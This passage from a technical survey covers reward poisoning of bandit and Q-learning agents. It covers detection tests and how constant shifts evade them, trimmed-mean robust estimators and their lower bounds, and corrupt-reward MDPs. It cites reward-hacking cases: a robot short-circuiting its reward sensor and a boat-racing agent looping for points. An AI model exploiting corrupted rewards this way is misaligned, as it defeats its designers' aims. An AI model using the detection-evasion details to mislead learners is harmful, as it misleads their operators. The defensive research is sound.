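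A small drop in an arm's mean reward may never cause an alarm. After the same 100 uncorrupted rewards, a permanent drop of less than 0.53 leaves the new mean inside every earlier interval, so only noise could set off the test. To detect a later drop of 0.1, the learner would first need about 4,300 uncorrupted rewards from the arm. But if two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5, a drop of just over 0.1 in the better arm is enough to reverse their order.

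The learner must also keep pulling the arm. If the other arm in the example has a mean of 0.5, the altered arm's average falls below that after 21 altered rewards. A learner that always picks the arm with the highest average then stops pulling the altered arm and never reaches the 49th altered reward. The guarantees of Wang, Wang and Wang therefore depend on how the learner explores.

### Detection guarantees and the first reward

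UCB keeps exploring because of its bonus. As long as there is no alarm, an arm's average can't fall more than β(1, δ) + β(n, δ) below its first reward r₁. After the first few rounds, the bonus, 3σ√(log t/n), is larger than β(n, δ), so the arm's score stays above r₁ − β(1, δ). If that bound is higher than the target arm's mean, UCB keeps returning to this arm.

Let D = r₁ − β(1, δ) − μ_target, where r₁ is the very first reward of the run. Wang, Wang and Wang prove that, if D is positive and there is no alarm, UCB pulls the target arm at most

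max{3C/D, 81σ²·log T/D², (π²K/(3δ))^(2/5)}

times, with probability at least 1 − 1/T³. Here C is the total corruption. Any adversary that makes the learner pull the target arm in nearly every round must therefore either accept a high risk of detection or spend an amount proportional to T.

Suppose two arms have means that differ by 0.5, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so β(1, δ) is 0.31. If the learner pulls the better arm first and receives exactly its mean reward, D is 0.19. The adversary then needs a total corruption of about 625 to make the learner pull the worse arm in nearly all of 10,000 rounds without being detected. With normally distributed noise, an uncorrupted first reward from the better arm makes D positive 97% of the time.

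The guarantee helps little when noise is large. With σ = 1, β(1, δ) is 3.12, while true means differ by at most 1. For it to apply, the first reward would have to be at least 2.12 above its mean, which happens with less than 2% of normally distributed rewards. When D is negative, Wang, Wang and Wang prove that an adversary can succeed with high probability using total corruption of order log T, with at most a δ chance of detection.

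For ε-greedy, they prove a similar bound that depends on the same condition, but it only becomes useful in extremely long runs. The bound can fail with a probability of more than 1/log T, which is 11% at 10,000 rounds, and it contains a constant that grows exponentially as D shrinks. In the example with σ = 0.1, this constant is above 10^17. For some algorithms, no such guarantee is possible. Wang, Wang and Wang construct an artificial one, designed to respond to particular reward sequences, that has regret of order log T on clean data but that an adversary can almost always redirect without detection.

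They simulated the attack of Jun and colleagues against learners with 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms for 20,000 rounds, repeating each experiment 20 times. The test, with δ = 0.05, detected the attack with high probability. When the learner used UCB, most alarms came soon after it had pulled each arm once, because this attack lowers averages sharply at the start. When it used ε-greedy, the alarms were more spread out. With 10 arms, the ε-greedy learner explored so much that it chose at random for the first 5,000 rounds.

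The conditions favoured detection. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but the arms' true means came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Arms typically differed by many times the noise, so the adversary had to make large changes. In the running example, the noise is at least as large as any difference between arms, and much smaller changes are enough.

### A constant shift from the first round

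Suppose a fault subtracts the same amount from every reward of an arm, starting with its first pull. Every running average is lower by this amount, so all the intervals move down together and still have a common point if they had one before. The probability of an alarm is therefore at most δ, as it is for uncorrupted rewards.

A better test for change would also fail. The altered rewards have exactly the distribution that honest rewards would have if the arm had a lower mean, so there is no change to detect.

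Jun and colleagues show that an adversary can succeed against a learner with regret of order log T by shifting the rewards of all arms except the target by a constant. The shift must be larger than the gap between the best arm's mean and the target's, and the total change to the rewards is the size of the shift times order log T. If all means lie in [0,1], a shift slightly above 1 is always large enough. An adversary can therefore choose a large enough shift using the same knowledge that lets the learner compute a plausible range.

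The detection guarantee avoids this problem because Wang, Wang and Wang allow true means of any size and assume that no one can control the first reward. An adversary then doesn't know in the first round how large a shift it needs. But their model lets the adversary change that reward, and if the means are known to lie in [0,1], the adversary can make D negative by lowering the reward enough.

Contextual bandits have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) consider false rewards drawn from a fixed distribution that meets all the learner's assumptions about honest rewards. They call this corruption hardly detectable without prior knowledge of the problem. Very low rewards would look suspicious in some applications, but they are normal in advertising, where most people don't click. They suggest that a learner with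 earlier data on each arm compare the arm's old average reward with its new one.

If the learner knows that every arm's true mean lies in [0,1], it can add [0,1] to each arm's list of intervals and raise an alarm when the intervals in a list have no point in common. This doesn't increase the bound on false alarms, because the true mean always lies in [0,1] and lies in all the other intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper by Wang, Wang and Wang doesn't include this extension.

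The extra interval makes the low-corruption attack on UCB harder. With δ = 0.05, a first reward of −5.38 gives an interval that ends at −2.26, so the learner raises an alarm at once. To mislead UCB for 10,000 rounds without an alarm, the adversary now needs about 50 false rewards and a total corruption of about 65, up from 3 and 18. But if a constant shift leaves an arm's mean inside [0,1], for example by moving it from 0.6 to 0.4, the learner still can't distinguish that arm from an honest one.

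### Detection compared with tolerance

Wang, Wang and Wang argue for detection because algorithms that tolerate corruption have higher regret. A learner can add their test to an ordinary algorithm. On clean data, the test raises a false alarm with probability at most δ and otherwise does not change the algorithm's behavior.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, with AT-DPT, a transformer trained against simulated attackers. In a clean environment, AT-DPT did worse, with an average regret of 12.4 compared with 8.9 for Thompson sampling. When each faced an attacker trained against it, AT-DPT's regret rose only to 14.5, while Thompson sampling's rose to 28.4. Under random corruption, Thompson sampling still did slightly better, with 12.0 compared with 14.2. On these figures, a corruption-tolerant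 learner is the better choice against a capable adversary, but perhaps not when the only problem is a faulty sensor.

The claim that detection adds little regret is harder to assess after an alarm, because the learner then has to decide what to do. Wang, Wang and Wang leave this open and mention restarting the estimates as one option. In the example with 100 uncorrupted rewards, restarting would be a mistake if the fault continued. The learner would discard its uncorrupted data and start again with rewards that average −2. The fault would then be a constant shift from the first round after the restart, so the test couldn't detect it.

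Keeping the old data and ignoring the new isn't safe either. The test shows that an arm's rewards have changed, but not which part of them is uncorrupted. The change may also have an ordinary cause, such as a shift in customers' tastes, and the learner should then follow the new rewards. A person could find out which explanation is right by inspecting the sensor or the log, but an unattended learner can't.

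A tolerant algorithm doesn't need to make this decision. Its guarantee depends on the total size of the corruption, so it covers constant shifts from the first round as well as sudden changes. In the UCB example, three false rewards with a total corruption of 18 kept the learner away from the better arm. An algorithm that allows for a budget of 18 adds 18/3 = 6 to the confidence radius after three pulls, which is enough to keep the better arm under consideration. But the budget must be set high enough in advance, or the algorithm has only the weaker guarantees that apply when the budget is unknown.

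Tests for changes and robust estimates both make deception harder. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a setting in which one player controls the rewards of a UCB learner, first making an arm attractive and then letting its reward drop. A test for changes limits how far the reward can drop without risking detection, and a robust estimate forces the player to create a larger false advantage first.

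The two also work together, because a test that raises no alarm limits how much corruption a tolerant algorithm has to allow for. Suppose an adversary can falsify the next 900 rewards from the arm with 100 honest rewards that average 1. If the range check is the only test, the adversary can replace each of the 900 with −5.38, for a total corruption of about 5,700. If it must also avoid triggering the test of averages, the arm's average after 1,000 pulls can't fall below about 0.28, which limits the total to about 720. This reduction depends on the 100 honest rewards. If the adversary is present from the first pull, the learner needs a separate limit on the number or total size of false rewards.

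## Heavy-tailed rewards: cut-offs estimated from data, and robust Q-learning

If a learner is given only the variance of honest rewards, its plausible range in the running example extends to about 1,000, and clipping to that range gives little protection. The learner can instead estimate its cut-offs from the observed rewards, even though some of those rewards are false. Most of the work in this section applies this idea to Q-learning, which has no built-in protection against false rewards.

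### Where ordinary Q-learning goes wrong

The table in Q-learning estimates the Q-function Q*, which gives the true value of each action in each state and satisfies

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)],

where r(s,a) is the mean reward and s′ is the random next state. The learner knows neither the mean rewards nor the transition probabilities, so it corrects one entry of its table Q after each observation:

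Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·(y + γ·max_a′ Q(s′,a′)).

Here y is the observed reward and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the entry is 2, the best entry for the next state is 3, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 moves the entry to 2.17, and a false reward of −1,000,000 moves it to about −99,998.

Later updates gradually correct the entry if the false rewards stop, but not if a fixed share of the rewards continues to be false. In 2024, Maity and Mitra proved that under Huber contamination, with suitably shrinking step sizes, the table converges to the Q-function of a different decision process. In that process, the mean of the observed rewards replaces the true mean, so collecting more data does not remove the error.

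The earlier example, in which false rewards of −999 and 999 reversed the choice between "left" and "right", is a special case of their proof. In the first of five states, left pays d and right pays −d. Either action leads with probability p to a state that pays 1 per step for a while, and otherwise to a state that pays nothing forever, so the future is worth the same after both. With probability ε, the adversary replaces the reward for left with −A and the reward for right with A, where

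A = ((2 − ε)d + κ)/ε

and κ is any positive number. Both entries are then off by 2d + κ. For d = 1, ε = 0.05 and κ = 1, A is 59, and the mean observed rewards become 0.95 − 0.05 × 59 = −2 for left and 2 for right.

Clipping to the known range [−1, 1] would leave the means at 0.9 and −0.9. Taking the median would work even better here, because the uncorrupted rewards contain no noise. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* points out that the median then recovers each true reward exactly, as long as most observations are uncorrupted. With 5% corruption and 21 observations of an action, the chance that most of them are corrupted is about one in a billion. Neither method is enough with heavy-tailed noise, because there may be no range to clip to and the median of a skewed distribution can differ from its mean.

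### Why no fixed cut-off separates honest rewards from false ones

If all that is known about the rewards is that their standard deviation σ is 1, a learner has to allow for genuine rewards 10 above the mean about once in 100 rounds. An adversary that corrupts 1% of the rewards can insert that same value, so the learner can't find a cut-off that separates genuine rewards from corrupted ones.

It can still choose a cut-off as a compromise. Suppose it clips every reward that lies more than B from the true mean. False rewards then shift the average by at most εB. Clipping also distorts the honest rewards, because a deviation of size x loses x − B. This loss is never more than x²/(4B), since x² − 4Bx + 4B² is the square of x − 2B and can't be negative. The average loss is therefore at most σ²/(4B), and the total error is at most

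εB + σ²/(4B).

This bound is smallest at B = σ/(2√ε), where it equals σ√ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, B is 5 and the error is at most 0.1. If B were raised to 50, false rewards alone could shift the average by 0.5, and if it were lowered to 0.5, the bound on the loss from clipping honest rewards would also be 0.5.

Unlike the plausible range, this cut-off doesn't depend on the number of rounds, because it is allowed to clip some honest rewards. However, calculating it requires σ and the true mean, and the learner is still trying to estimate that mean. If σ is known and all means are known to lie in [0,1], the learner can clip to [−5, 6] and keep the error below about 0.11. Otherwise, it has to estimate the cut-offs from the data.

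### The trimmed mean

The robust Q-learning algorithms use a trimmed mean by Lugosi and Mendelson. In the 2024 version, the learner has M rewards, of which at most a share ε is false, and chooses an error probability δ. It then takes four steps:

1. It splits the rewards into two halves of M/2.
2. It computes ζ = 8ε + 24·log(4/δ)/M, the share of rewards to clip at each end.
3. It sorts the first half. The lower cut-off is the value at position ζM/2, and the upper cut-off is the value at position (1 − ζ)M/2.
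4. It clips every reward in the second half to these cut-offs and averages the results.

Suppose an arm has mean 0.5 and normal noise with σ = 1, and 1% of its 10,000 observed rewards have been replaced with false values of 1,000,000. The ordinary average is about 10,000. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, ζ is 0.094, so the cut-offs are the values at positions 472 and 4,528 of the 5,000 sorted rewards in the first half of the data. If the false rewards are spread evenly over the two halves, the cut-offs are about −0.81 and 1.87. Each false reward in the second half counts as 1.87, and the trimmed mean is about 0.52. Clipping to the plausible range of the running example would give about 0.56, so estimated cut-offs can be more accurate even when the noise is light-tailed.

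The factor of 8 in ζ provides a safety margin. An adversary that chooses which rewards to falsify could put them all in the first half, where their share would be 2ε. The learner still clips at least four times that share at each end, so there must be honest rewards beyond both cut-offs. By Chebyshev's inequality, honest rewards can't be that numerous very far from the mean, which keeps the cut-offs within a distance of order σ/√ε. A share ε of false rewards can therefore shift the average by an amount of order σ√ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most a constant times

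σ(√ε + √(log(4/δ)/M)).

The first term stays the same however much data the learner collects. The second term is the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as M grows.

The method needs a lot of data. The lower cut-off is below the upper one only if ζ is less than 1/2. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the term 8ε is 0.4, so 24·log(400)/M has to be below 0.1, which requires at least 1,438 rewards. The formal condition in the 2024 theorem, δ ≥ 4e^(−M/2), holds with only 12 rewards, but ζ is then 12.4, and a share can't exceed 1. At ε = 0.01, the learner needs 343 rewards. At ε = 1/16, no amount of data is enough, and the theorem covers only smaller values of ε.

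Even with enough data, the cut-offs can be very close together. With ε = 0.05 and 2,000 rewards, they are roughly the 47th and 53rd percentiles, so the trimmed mean is almost a median. This works well for symmetric noise, but it ignores rare rewards that contribute to the true mean. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 10 in 1% of rounds and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.1. With ε = 0.01, both cut-offs are almost certainly 0, so the estimate is 0 even if no rewards are corrupted.

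### The 2024 algorithm

Maity and Mitra first applied the trimmed mean to synchronous Q-learning, in which a simulator produces a new reward and next state for every state-action pair in each iteration. The adversary knows the whole decision process and everything the learner observes. It can falsify any or all of the rewards in an iteration, but at every point it can have corrupted at most a fraction ε of the iterations so far.

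The learner stores all rewards it has observed for each pair of state and action. In each iteration, it computes the trimmed mean of this history and uses it in the update in place of the latest reward. Before doing so, it checks the trimmed mean against a threshold G_t. An estimate above G_t becomes G_t, and one below −G_t becomes −G_t. After a short initial period, the threshold is

G_t = r̄ + c₀·r̄·(√(log(4/δ₁)/t) + √ε).

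For bounded rewards, r̄ is a limit on their size. For heavy-tailed rewards, it is the larger of σ and a limit on the size of the means, which must be at least 1. The constant c₀ comes from the guarantee for the trimmed mean. The error probability for one estimate is δ₁ = δ/(2SAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10,000 iterations, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and r̄ = c₀ = 1, the threshold is about 1.8 in iteration 41 and falls to about 1.14 by the last iteration.

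Both steps are necessary. Late in this run, the threshold allows any estimate between about −1.14 and 1.14. If the learner used an ordinary average, one huge false reward could move the estimate from 1 to −1.14, which is within the threshold but has the wrong sign.

The trimmed mean avoids this with high probability, but in rare cases it fails and can return an arbitrarily large number. The proof needs a bound on the size of the Q-table entries that holds in every run, because random next states add noise in proportion to that size. The threshold provides this bound, 3c₀r̄/(1 − γ). The threshold is loose enough to allow for the trimmed mean's normal error, so it almost never changes an estimate after the initial period.

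After T iterations with step size log T/((1 − γ)T), the largest error in the table is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most the initial error divided by T plus terms of order

r̄·log T·√(log(SAT/δ))/((1 − γ)^(5/2)·√T) + r̄√ε/(1 − γ).

The abstract gives the corruption term as order ε, but the theorem proves order √ε. The term includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ) because error in the reward estimates accumulates over future steps, discounted by γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1.

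The first of the two terms is present even with clean data, and it shrinks slowly. Ignoring constants, with γ = 0.9 and 40 state-action pairs, it is still above 100 after 10,000 iterations, although no entry of the true Q-function can exceed 10 if r̄ is 1. It takes over a billion iterations to fall to 1, the size of the corruption term at ε = 0.01.

The small δ₁ also makes the trimmed mean's requirements stricter. With ε = 0.05 and the figures above, the learner needs about 4,700 observations of each pair, nearly half the run, before its cut-offs are in the right order. A practical version would have to use smaller constants than the proof does. It would also need a way to update the estimates with less computation, since the current method processes the entire history of every pair in every iteration.

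### Why the square root is unavoidable

The 2024 paper only conjectured that no method could avoid the √ε term. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* proves it by constructing two decision processes that look identical to the learner but have different Q-functions. The main idea can be shown with a single state and action. Suppose the honest reward is always 0, and the adversary replaces it with 10 in 1% of rounds. Now suppose the honest reward is 10 in 1% of rounds and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of 0.99. In this second case, the adversary inserts only values drawn from the honest distribution. The learner sees data from the same distribution in both cases, but the true mean is 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

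If we replace 1% with ε and 10 with σ/√ε, the means differ by σ√ε. If the process continues forever with discount factor γ, the Q-values differ by σ√ε/(1 − γ). By the theorem, for any estimator, some decision process and adversary make the error at least a constant times this amount with probability at least 1/4. This holds for any number of samples, even when the learner observes every state and action in every round.

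The same example shows why the trimmed mean ignores the rare reward of 10. If 1% of the rewards may be false, a learner that accepts the 10 will overestimate the arm if that reward is false, and one that rejects it will underestimate the arm if it is honest. If the learner knew that honest rewards never exceed 1, it could tell that the 10 was false.

### Learning from a single sequence of actions

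Most learners have no simulator and update only the state-action pair they have just visited. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* extends the algorithm to this asynchronous setting, under Huber contamination. The learner uses 0 as its reward estimate until it has probably visited every pair often enough. After that, it uses the trimmed mean of the pair's reward history, or 0 if that mean exceeds the threshold.

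This version has a corruption term of order

√ε/(λ_min(1 − γ)),

where λ_min is the share of steps in which the learner visits the rarest pair. If the learner visits some pair in only one step out of 1,000, the guarantee is 1,000 times weaker than the lower bound. Neither the algorithm nor the lower bound was obviously to blame. A rare pair has fewer observations, so one might expect corruption to do more harm there. But under Huber contamination, corruption strikes each visit with the same probability, so a share ε of the rare pair's rewards is false on average, as for any other pair.

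An adversary that chooses which steps to corrupt is much more dangerous. With a budget of 0.1% of all steps, it could falsify every reward from a state-action pair that the learner visits in 0.1% of steps. A trimmed mean can't recover that pair's true reward, because every sample is false.

### Updating in batches

In July 2026, Maity and Mitra closed the gap for Huber contamination with an algorithm that updates the table much less often. A share ε_R of the rewards can be false. The algorithm also tolerates an adversary or a faulty sensor that may replace the observed next state with any other state in a share ε_S of the steps.

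The algorithm divides the T steps into K epochs of equal length and keeps the table fixed during each epoch. Whenever the learner visits a pair, it adds the observed reward to one list and the look-ahead value, max_a′ Q(s′,a′) for the observed next state, to another. At the end of the epoch, it takes a trimmed mean of the rewards, clips this to a threshold as before, and takes an ordinary average of the look-ahead values after clipping them to a known interval. It then updates the whole table once:

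Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·(reward estimate + γ·look-ahead estimate).

If the learner didn't visit a pair during the epoch, it uses 0 for both estimates. The number of epochs only needs to grow with log T, so each epoch can be long enough for accurate estimates.

The two lists need different treatment because a false reward can be any number, but a false next state must be one of the states in the table, so its look-ahead value is one of the table's entries. The proof shows that all entries stay between −V and V, where V is of order 1/(1 − γ). Clipping the look-ahead values therefore never changes them, and an ordinary average is enough. A share ε_S of false next states can shift that average by at most about 2V·ε_S.

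In the paper's central comparison, the error from corruption is of order ε when the range of the honest values is known, and of order √ε when only their variance is known. At ε = 0.01, these are 0.01 and 0.1, before multiplying the first by the width of the range and the second by the standard deviation σ. To cut the error to a tenth, the share of false values, ε, must fall by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

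The width can cancel much of this advantage. In the running example, an arm with mean 0.5 is 5.89 from either end of the plausible range, so 1% of false rewards can shift its clipped average by 0.059, compared with σ√ε = 0.1. The look-ahead values have a similar problem. In the final guarantee, the corruption terms are of order

ε_S/(1 − γ)² and √ε_R/(1 − γ),

apart from factors for the scale of the rewards. If both shares are 1%, the two terms are equal at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the term for false states is 100 and the term for false rewards is 10. False states do more harm when the learner looks far ahead, even though their term contains ε instead of √ε.

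When only rewards are false, the remaining term √ε_R/(1 − γ) has the same order as the lower bound and no longer depends on λ_min. Maity and Mitra attribute the improvement to the smaller variance of batch updates. The old factor of 1/λ_min came from an upper bound, so the earlier algorithm may perform better than its guarantee. Batches also improve the term for ordinary noise, which was proportional to λ_min^(−3/2) in the asynchronous algorithm and is now proportional to 1/√λ_min. If the rarest pair appears once in 1,000 steps, the new factor is 1,000 times smaller.

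The data requirements are again severe. With 10 states and 4 actions visited equally often, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the theorem applies from about 24 million steps, divided into 340 epochs. The trimmed mean in this paper clips a larger share than the 2024 version because the number of false rewards is now random:

ζ = 12ε + 152·log(8/δ)/M.

At ε = 0.05, the first term alone is 0.6, so the cut-offs can never be in the right order. At ε = 0.01 they can be, but the algorithm uses such a small δ for each estimate that the learner needs about 12,000 observations of every pair in every epoch, which takes roughly 190 million steps in this example. The paper notes that ζ must be a proper share for the cut-offs to exist, and that Lugosi and Mendelson implicitly assume the same.

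The simulations suggest the method can work with far less data. They use a grid world with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5. One experiment used epochs of at most 10,000 steps, or an average of at most 2.5 observations for each of the 4,000 state-action pairs. With false rewards of −1,000,000 in 0.1% to 1% of steps, along with random false next states, ordinary Q-learning failed, while the batch algorithm's table settled near the correct one. Other runs had 20% corruption, for which the formula gives ζ above 2.4, so the simulated version must have used different cut-offs from the theorem's.

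The simulations also measure only the largest error in the table, which can exaggerate the harm to the learner's decisions. False rewards of −1,000,000 in 0.1% of steps lower every entry by about 2,000 in the long run, although true entries are at most 20. If all entries fall by the same amount, the best action in each state stays the best. The attack still harms ordinary Q-learning in a run of realistic length, because false rewards hit some entries more often than others by chance. An adversary that wanted the learner to choose a particular wrong action would lower some rewards and raise others, as in the five-state example.

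### Choosing ε

All these algorithms need ε, the share of corrupted rewards, as an input. An upper bound is enough, but the guarantee then depends on that bound instead of the true share. If 0.1% of rewards are corrupted and ε is set to 1%, the corruption term rises from 0.032σ to 0.1σ, ignoring constants. The algorithm also clips more uncorrupted rewards, which matters most when their distribution is skewed.

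Assuming too small a share is more dangerous. If the learner sets ε to 0.01 in the 2024 trimmed mean and has plenty of data, ζ is about 0.08. Once more than 8% of the rewards are false and lie on the same side, the cut-off on that side is a false reward, and the error is unbounded. The asynchronous algorithm also requires λ_min. The learner can estimate it from its own visits, but *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* notes that guarantees for finite runs with such an estimate appear to be unavailable, even without corruption.

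A learner can't find a safe value of ε from the rewards alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a learner can't construct a confidence interval for the true mean without a known limit on the share of false rewards. For normal rewards with σ = 1, the largest error of the median rises from 0.07 at 5% false rewards to 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half. A learner that knew only that fewer than half the rewards were false would therefore need an infinitely wide interval, even if none were false.

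### Bandits with unbounded contamination

The same methods are useful in bandits, where the learner only has to find the best arm. A small error in the estimated means matters only if it changes their order. But if two arms have means that are too close, corruption can make them indistinguishable, and the learner can't keep its regret at order log T.

For normal rewards with σ = 1, Agrawal and colleagues calculate the smallest gap that a learner can detect:

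Δ_min = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is twice the largest error of the median, because the adversary can lower the better arm and raise the worse one. It is 0.025 at ε = 0.01 and 0.13 at ε = 0.05. Two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.5 become indistinguishable once about 3.8% of the rewards from each are false. If the adversary corrupts only the better arm, it has to falsify about 7.4% of that arm's rewards to bring its median below that of the other, compared with the 1.7% that misleads a learner that averages clipped rewards.

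The CRIMED algorithm estimates each arm's mean by its median. After some initial pulls of every arm, it gives each arm an index that grows with the number of times the arm has been pulled and with the evidence that it is worse than the arm that currently looks best. It always pulls the arm with the lowest index. The evidence counts only to the extent that corruption can't explain it, so an arm whose median is slightly lower keeps getting pulls.

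Agrawal and colleagues tested CRIMED on three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1% corruption. In one setting, the false rewards were around 10 for the two worse arms and around −20 for the best one. This changed the average observed rewards to about 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79, so the best arm looked the worst. A version of the algorithm that used ordinary averages and assumed no corruption had regret proportional to the number of rounds, while CRIMED's regret grew only logarithmically. A variant with a single initial pull per arm did better still, and they think CRIMED's longer initial phase is needed only for the proof.

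The median works here because a normal distribution is symmetric. For heavy-tailed rewards, Basu and colleagues instead use Huber's estimator, the value around which the observations' deviations sum to zero after each is clipped at a fixed limit. With a very large limit, the estimator is the ordinary average, and with a very small one it is close to the median. The learner can therefore choose how much protection to trade for accuracy on skewed data. Their algorithm, HuberUCB, adds a confidence bonus to each arm's estimate and pulls the arm with the highest sum.

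In their lower bounds on regret, corruption reduces the gap Δ between two arms to

(1 − ε)Δ − 2εσ

when Δ is small compared with σ. With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this corrupted gap is 0.079 at ε = 0.01 and disappears at about 4.8%. Since the number of pulls needed to tell arms apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, 1% corruption raises it by about 60%. Skewed distributions can be harder still. In the example with a rare reward of 10, 1% corruption was enough to hide a difference of 0.1 completely.

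Computing a robust estimate after every observation is slow, so Basu and colleagues also give a faster version that recomputes Huber's estimator only when the number of observations reaches a power of 2 and uses a quick approximation in between. The total computation then grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of its square, and the regret guarantee stays similar. The batch Q-learning algorithm stores every reward and look-ahead value of an epoch. To avoid this, Maity and Mitra suggest robust estimators that process one observation at a time and keep only a compact summary.

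## Rewards that are always wrong in certain states

A trimmed mean works because most of the rewards it is computed from are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) gives an example of a state where every reward is wrong. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. This happens on every visit, so more visits only make the robot more confident in the wrong value.

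A robot that always receives a falsely high reward in the shower will spend nearly all its time there. The corruption budget C then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and guarantees stated in terms of C become useless. Tests for changes over time don't help either, because the reward function never changes.

### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt and colleagues model this as a corrupt reward MDP. It is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s for each state s. If the true reward in state s is R(s), the learner observes

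R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

C_s leaves the reward unchanged in an honest state, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The basic model has no noise, and R and C_s stay fixed, so a single visit to a state gives the learner all the reward information it can get from that state.

The model also covers rewards that a designer specified badly. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. The scoring program worked as written, but the score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

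### Why no learner can succeed in general

Suppose a learner can move freely between two states, A and B, and observes a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. These rewards may be correct, in which case it should stay in A. But a fault may be swapping them, in which case the true rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B, and it should stay in B. The learner makes the same observations in both cases.

If the agent spends a share p of its time in A, it loses 1 − p per round in the first case and p in the second. One of these is at least 1/2, while the worst possible loss is 1. An agent that picks a state by a single coin toss and stays there has an expected loss of 1/2 per round in either case, so learning cannot improve on chance in the worst case.

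The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues extends this to any number of states. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each reward function R with 1 − R and changes the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. Any policy then behaves identically in both cases, and its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 per round.

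All rewards in this proof lie in [0,1], so the theorem holds even for a learner that knows the exact range of honest rewards.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the learner can reach every state, can stay in any state, and has many good states to choose from.

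Yet a learner can still lose almost all the available reward. Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. The learner settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. But if the fault has swapped the highest and lowest rewards, that state's true reward is 0.1, and the state that seemed worst has a true reward of 1. The learner then loses 0.9 per round, even though only two states are corrupt. A Bayesian learner that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true ones has the same problem, because it ends up preferring some observed value, and the state with that value may be corrupt.

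What does help is information about a state from somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Here corruption depends on where the learner is when it receives the information, so a false reading in the shower doesn't affect what it hears in the kitchen. They prove that the learner can find all the true rewards if, for every state, at least one of two conditions holds:

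- it can observe that state's reward from a safe state, or
- it can observe that state's reward from more than 2q different states.

In the second case, at most q of the observations are false, so a majority vote gives the right answer and the regret per round tends to zero. However, the bound on the learning time is very large because the learner in the proof explores by walking at random. With 10 states, 4 actions and at most 5 expected steps between any two states by the best route, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

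Ordinary reinforcement learning never meets these conditions unless some other source guarantees uncorrupted rewards, because the learner observes each state's reward only from that state. Careful human evaluations of situations, given while the agent is back in the lab, could meet them. Stories that describe many states could too, if the agent can hear them in enough places. Learning from a supervisor's actions is less reliable, because those actions mostly give information about states close to the current one.

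Without a second source of information, the learner can at least avoid staking everything on one state. A quantilising agent visits all states, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. In the easy environment, at least a share 1 − δ of the states qualify when none are safe. If q of n states are corrupt and worth nothing, the agent's expected true reward is at least

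δ·(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).

The best choice is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the regret per round to 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². This bound is about 0.06 if one state in 1,000 is corrupt and 0.36 if one in 25 is.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. With four goal tiles, Q-learning earned an average true reward of 0.009, while the quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With one goal tile, the quantilising agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on δ. These results are unexpected, because all three values of δ should have selected the same two tiles and given about 0.45. The method depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

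### Smooth rewards and spiky corruption

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, get the second source of information from neighbouring states. They assume a distance d between states, scaled so that true rewards never differ by more than the distance:

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) for all states s and s′.

Observed rewards may break this rule. For any pair of states, the violation is the amount by which the difference in observed rewards exceeds the distance, and the total violation of a state adds this up over all other states:

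V(s) = Σ_s′ max(0, |R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| − d(s, s′)).

The paper has min instead of max, which must be a misprint, since with min every pair that breaks the rule would contribute zero. Corruption is spiky if every corrupt state has a larger total violation than any honest state.

Suppose five states lie in a row, one unit apart, with true rewards of 4, 5, 5, 4 and 4. A fault raises the second state's observed reward to 11. That state's total violation is 6 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 20, because it conflicts with all four other states. Each of the others conflicts only with the second state, so their totals are 6, 5, 5 and 4.

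Smoothness alone doesn't avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, because the mirror image of a smooth reward function is just as smooth. Excluding a mirrored world requires the second condition. If at least one state is uncorrupted, smooth false rewards violate that condition because the corrupt states don't stand out.

### Flagging states and replacing their rewards

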